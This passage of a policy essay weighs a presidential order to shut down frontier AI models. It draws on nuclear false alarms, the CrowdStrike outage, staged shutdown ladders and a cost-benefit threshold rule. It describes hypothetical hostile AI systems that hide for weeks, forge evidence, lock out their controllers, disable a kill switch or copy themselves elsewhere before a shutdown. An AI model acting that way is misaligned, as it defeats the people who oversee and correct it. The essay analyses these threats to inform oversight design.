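On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters in Colorado falsely showed a large Soviet missile attack because somebody had let a training scenario into the live system. Fighter jets took off, and so did the President's emergency command aircraft, without him on board. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles and called off the alert within minutes.

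In June 1980 a faulty 46-cent computer chip made American warning screens show incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing in ways that made no sense, and the sensors had detected no missiles. The same chip caused another alarm three days later. During one of these alarms (accounts differ on which), Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to wake the President when he learned in another call that there was no attack.

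On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars later detected no missiles. Sunlight on high clouds had set off the warning.

In the American cases, officers had a second, independent source of evidence. Petrov had to decide before radar could confirm or rule out an attack, so he relied on his own sense of what one would look like. An official facing an AI alarm could check the developer's logs against the victim's records and a telecoms carrier's traffic data, since it would be harder for a hostile system to falsify all three. Relying on intuition, as Petrov did, would be less reliable because nobody yet has a sense of what a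 real AI emergency looks like.

Since a company can restart a model, a President could reasonably shut one down on weaker evidence than the nuclear officers needed. The President also has to worry more about dismissing a real warning. OpenAI's staff dismissed the alert of 27 June, although the problem was real. A missile warning proves true or false within about half an hour, but an AI agent may stay hidden for weeks, so officials who wrongly do nothing may go on believing they were right.

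### What stopping would cost

Nobody has ever shut down all frontier models, so any estimate of the cost has to start from other events.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

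The grounding of aircraft on 11 September 2001 also took much longer to reverse than to carry out. Controllers cleared the sky in under three hours, but passenger flights began to return only on 13 September. Congress later gave the airlines up to $5 billion in compensation, which also covered the slump in flying during the rest of the year. The grounding itself therefore probably cost the airlines less than that, but the figure leaves out the cost of stranded passengers and delayed cargo.

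Anthropic's June shutdown was a mild test because customers could fall back on the company's older models, an option that a wider order would remove. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller businesses are especially likely to depend on the same few frontier models. The article also cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 per cent said their organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. Those organisations have probably never practised working without their agents either.

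Security teams depend on AI as well. Hugging Face used it to detect the July attack and then to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. The company first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. A shutdown order to the big American developers would not have stopped that analysis, but a defender using a commercial model would have lost access to it during an attack.

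The figure of $50 billion for a 72-hour shutdown of every American frontier model is a guess, and perhaps a high one. It is about nine times Parametrix's estimate of the losses from the CrowdStrike outage. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, or $82 billion a day, so a three-day shutdown would cost $50 billion if it cut output by a fifth, which seems too large a drop at present. A 5 per cent drop lasting 12 days would cost about the same, and is easier to imagine if businesses were slow to recover. Neither calculation includes deaths in hospitals that lost a tool they needed.

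Businesses can reduce the disruption from a shutdown by preparing. Guccione recommends that they list the models they depend on and have a fallback for their most important work. Barlet suggests that they not depend on a single supplier.

The cost also affects who is willing to act. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch", even where one is trivial to build. A company that shuts down its model loses money immediately, but if the model keeps running, other people may suffer most of the harm. The company is therefore likely to wait too long, while a President, who would not bear the cost, might act too soon.

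### A switch that causes the disaster

In the Washington Examiner, Bambauer and Nguyen argue that a kill switch could cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. In their example, a rogue AI has locked out its controllers and disabled air traffic control while planes are in the air, and is now attacking the electricity grid. They believe a switch would add new dangers without stopping such an attack.

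One argument against the switch is that an AI system capable of such an attack could probably disable it first, so the switch would fail in the emergency that justified building it. The switch would still work at other times, when a false alarm or a forged order could cut off AI that airports and power companies had come to rely on. The Indian Express raises a related concern that power grids and financial systems are too interconnected for an abrupt shutdown to be safe.

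In the CrowdStrike outage, software meant to protect computers crashed millions of them. It could do this because customers had given it deep access to their machines. A single switch that stopped every frontier model at once would carry the same risk on a larger scale.

A staged shutdown avoids much of that risk. Colgan and colleagues describe a ladder of six responses:

1. The developer or the business using the system detects the problem.
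2. Companies disconnect the system voluntarily and revoke its credentials.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The operator shuts down the data centre.
5. The government makes network companies cut the data centre off.
6. A utility or the government disconnects it from the electricity grid.

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive step. Vermeer thinks local measures could be enough for the AI incidents seen so far. Most mistakes at the earlier steps would do little damage, and none would cause a blackout.

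Officials can also phase in a broad shutdown. When controllers ordered planes to land on September 11, 2001, pilots kept flying until they reached a runway. An AI shutdown order could likewise give hospitals and power companies an hour to switch to an older model before the newest one stopped.

But a hostile system could use that hour to copy itself elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work if the system can re-establish itself faster than people can detect it and give the order. If officials knew which machines to suspect, they could reduce this risk by cutting those machines' network links immediately and taking more time to decide whether to cut everyone else's.

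Bambauer and Nguyen may also be right that the switch would do nothing in the most extreme cases, and staging does not solve this problem. An AI that has locked people out of its servers will defeat the early steps. Colgan and colleagues think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify.

### A rule for deciding

A simple rule makes the trade-off clearer. The President should order a shutdown if

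p × e × L > C

where *p* is the chance that the threat is real, *e* is the order's reach, *L* is the harm that the threat would still do if nobody stopped it, and *C* is the cost of the shutdown. Multiplying *e* by *L* gives the harm that the order would prevent if the threat were real. Multiplying by *p* allows for the chance that it is not.

The lowest chance that justifies a shutdown is *C* / (*e* × *L*). If *C* is $50 billion and *L* is $2 trillion, both invented figures, that chance is 2.5% divided by *e*.

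| Reach of the order | Harm prevented if the threat is real | Lowest chance that justifies a shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $1.8 trillion | 2.8% |
| 0.5 | $1 trillion | 5% |
| 0.3 | $600 billion | 8.3% |
| 0.2 | $400 billion | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | $200 billion | 25% |

The chance that a typical alarm is real may fall below these thresholds, even though they look low. Suppose that a crisis has a 1 per cent chance of occurring in any year, the warning system detects 90 per cent of crises, and a year without a crisis has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. In 1,000 such years there would be 10 crises, 9 of which would set off an alarm. The other 990 years would produce 99 false alarms. Only 9 of the 108 alarms, or about 8 per cent, would be real.

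At 8 per cent, the break-even reach is 0.3, so the President should order the shutdown if its reach is 0.5 but not if it is 0.2. Even if his advisers agreed completely about the alarm, the decision would still depend on where the copies of the model were running.

Ninety per cent detection may be optimistic, since Anthropic's monitoring missed half of its simulated attacks every time. If the system detected only half of real crises, 5 alarms in 104 would be real, or 4.8 per cent, and even an order with a reach of 0.5 would narrowly fail the test. Halving false alarms would help more than perfect detection. If detection stayed at 90 per cent but the chance of a false alarm in a quiet year fell from 10 per cent to 5, about 15 per cent of alarms would be real, compared with 9 per cent if detection were perfect and the false alarm rate stayed the same.

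A second check would help even more. Suppose an independent test confirms 90 per cent of real alarms but only 10 per cent of false ones. Of the original 108 alarms, it would confirm about 8 real ones and 10 false ones, so a confirmed alarm would have a 45 per cent chance of being real. The American officers made a similar check in 1979 when they looked at their radars.

The check takes time, though, and *L* shrinks as the harm happens. With a reach of 0.5, acting on all 108 alarms would prevent $9 trillion of harm and cost $5.4 trillion, a net gain of $3.6 trillion over the 1,000 years. Waiting for the check gives a larger gain if less than about 44 per cent of the harm happens in the meantime. If more does, the President should act first and check afterwards. By 20 July the attack on Hugging Face had been over for a week, so *L* was zero and no order could have been worth its cost.

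The rule also supports starting with a small shutdown. Suppose that suspending one company's model would cost $1 billion and have a reach of 0.4. This would be justified if the threat had at least a 0.125 per cent chance of being real. Stopping every frontier model might raise the reach to 0.5 but would cost $49 billion more. Spending that much to add 0.1 to the reach would be justified only if the threat had at least a 24.5 per cent chance of being real. After an ordinary alarm with an 8 per cent chance of being real, the President should therefore suspend the one model and leave the others running.

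### Where the rule fails

The rule gives strange answers when the threat is human extinction. If each of 8 billion lives is worth $10 million, *L* is $80 quadrillion, not counting people not yet born. With a reach of 0.5 and a cost of $50 billion, the rule would justify a shutdown if the chance of extinction were about one in 800,000. Almost any alarm would meet that threshold, and the risk on an ordinary day might too. People who want to ban superintelligence may accept this conclusion. Others will think that no government should shut down much of its economy over a probability that nobody could distinguish from zero.

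Reach is also misleading in such a case. The rule assumes that stopping half of the copies prevents half of the harm, but a threat that could kill everyone might need only one surviving copy. In the cases where Gruetzemacher considers regaining control impossible, the order may prevent nothing, and then the rule would not justify it, however great the harm. When reach might be zero, the rule gives the President little guidance, even if *L* is enormous.

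A more ordinary problem is that nobody knows *p*. The 1 per cent chance of a crisis is invented, and a few months of AI incidents provide too little evidence for a better estimate. If one adviser says 0.1 per cent and another says 20 per cent, the average will depend mostly on which advisers the President consulted.

The rule also treats each alarm separately. A President who followed it with a reach of 0.5 would shut everything down about once every nine years, and 11 of every 12 shutdowns would be mistakes. After two or three mistaken shutdowns, companies might obey more slowly, and enough customers might move to foreign models to push the next order's reach below the 0.3 needed to justify it.

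When the probabilities are unknown, it makes sense to prefer steps that are easy to reverse and give officials time to learn more. Suspending one model for a few hours does both. A law could also tie larger steps to facts that officials can check without estimating a probability, such as whether the developer can still stop the model when asked. If the developer can't, that is good evidence of a real threat, but it also suggests that a government order to shut the model down may not work.
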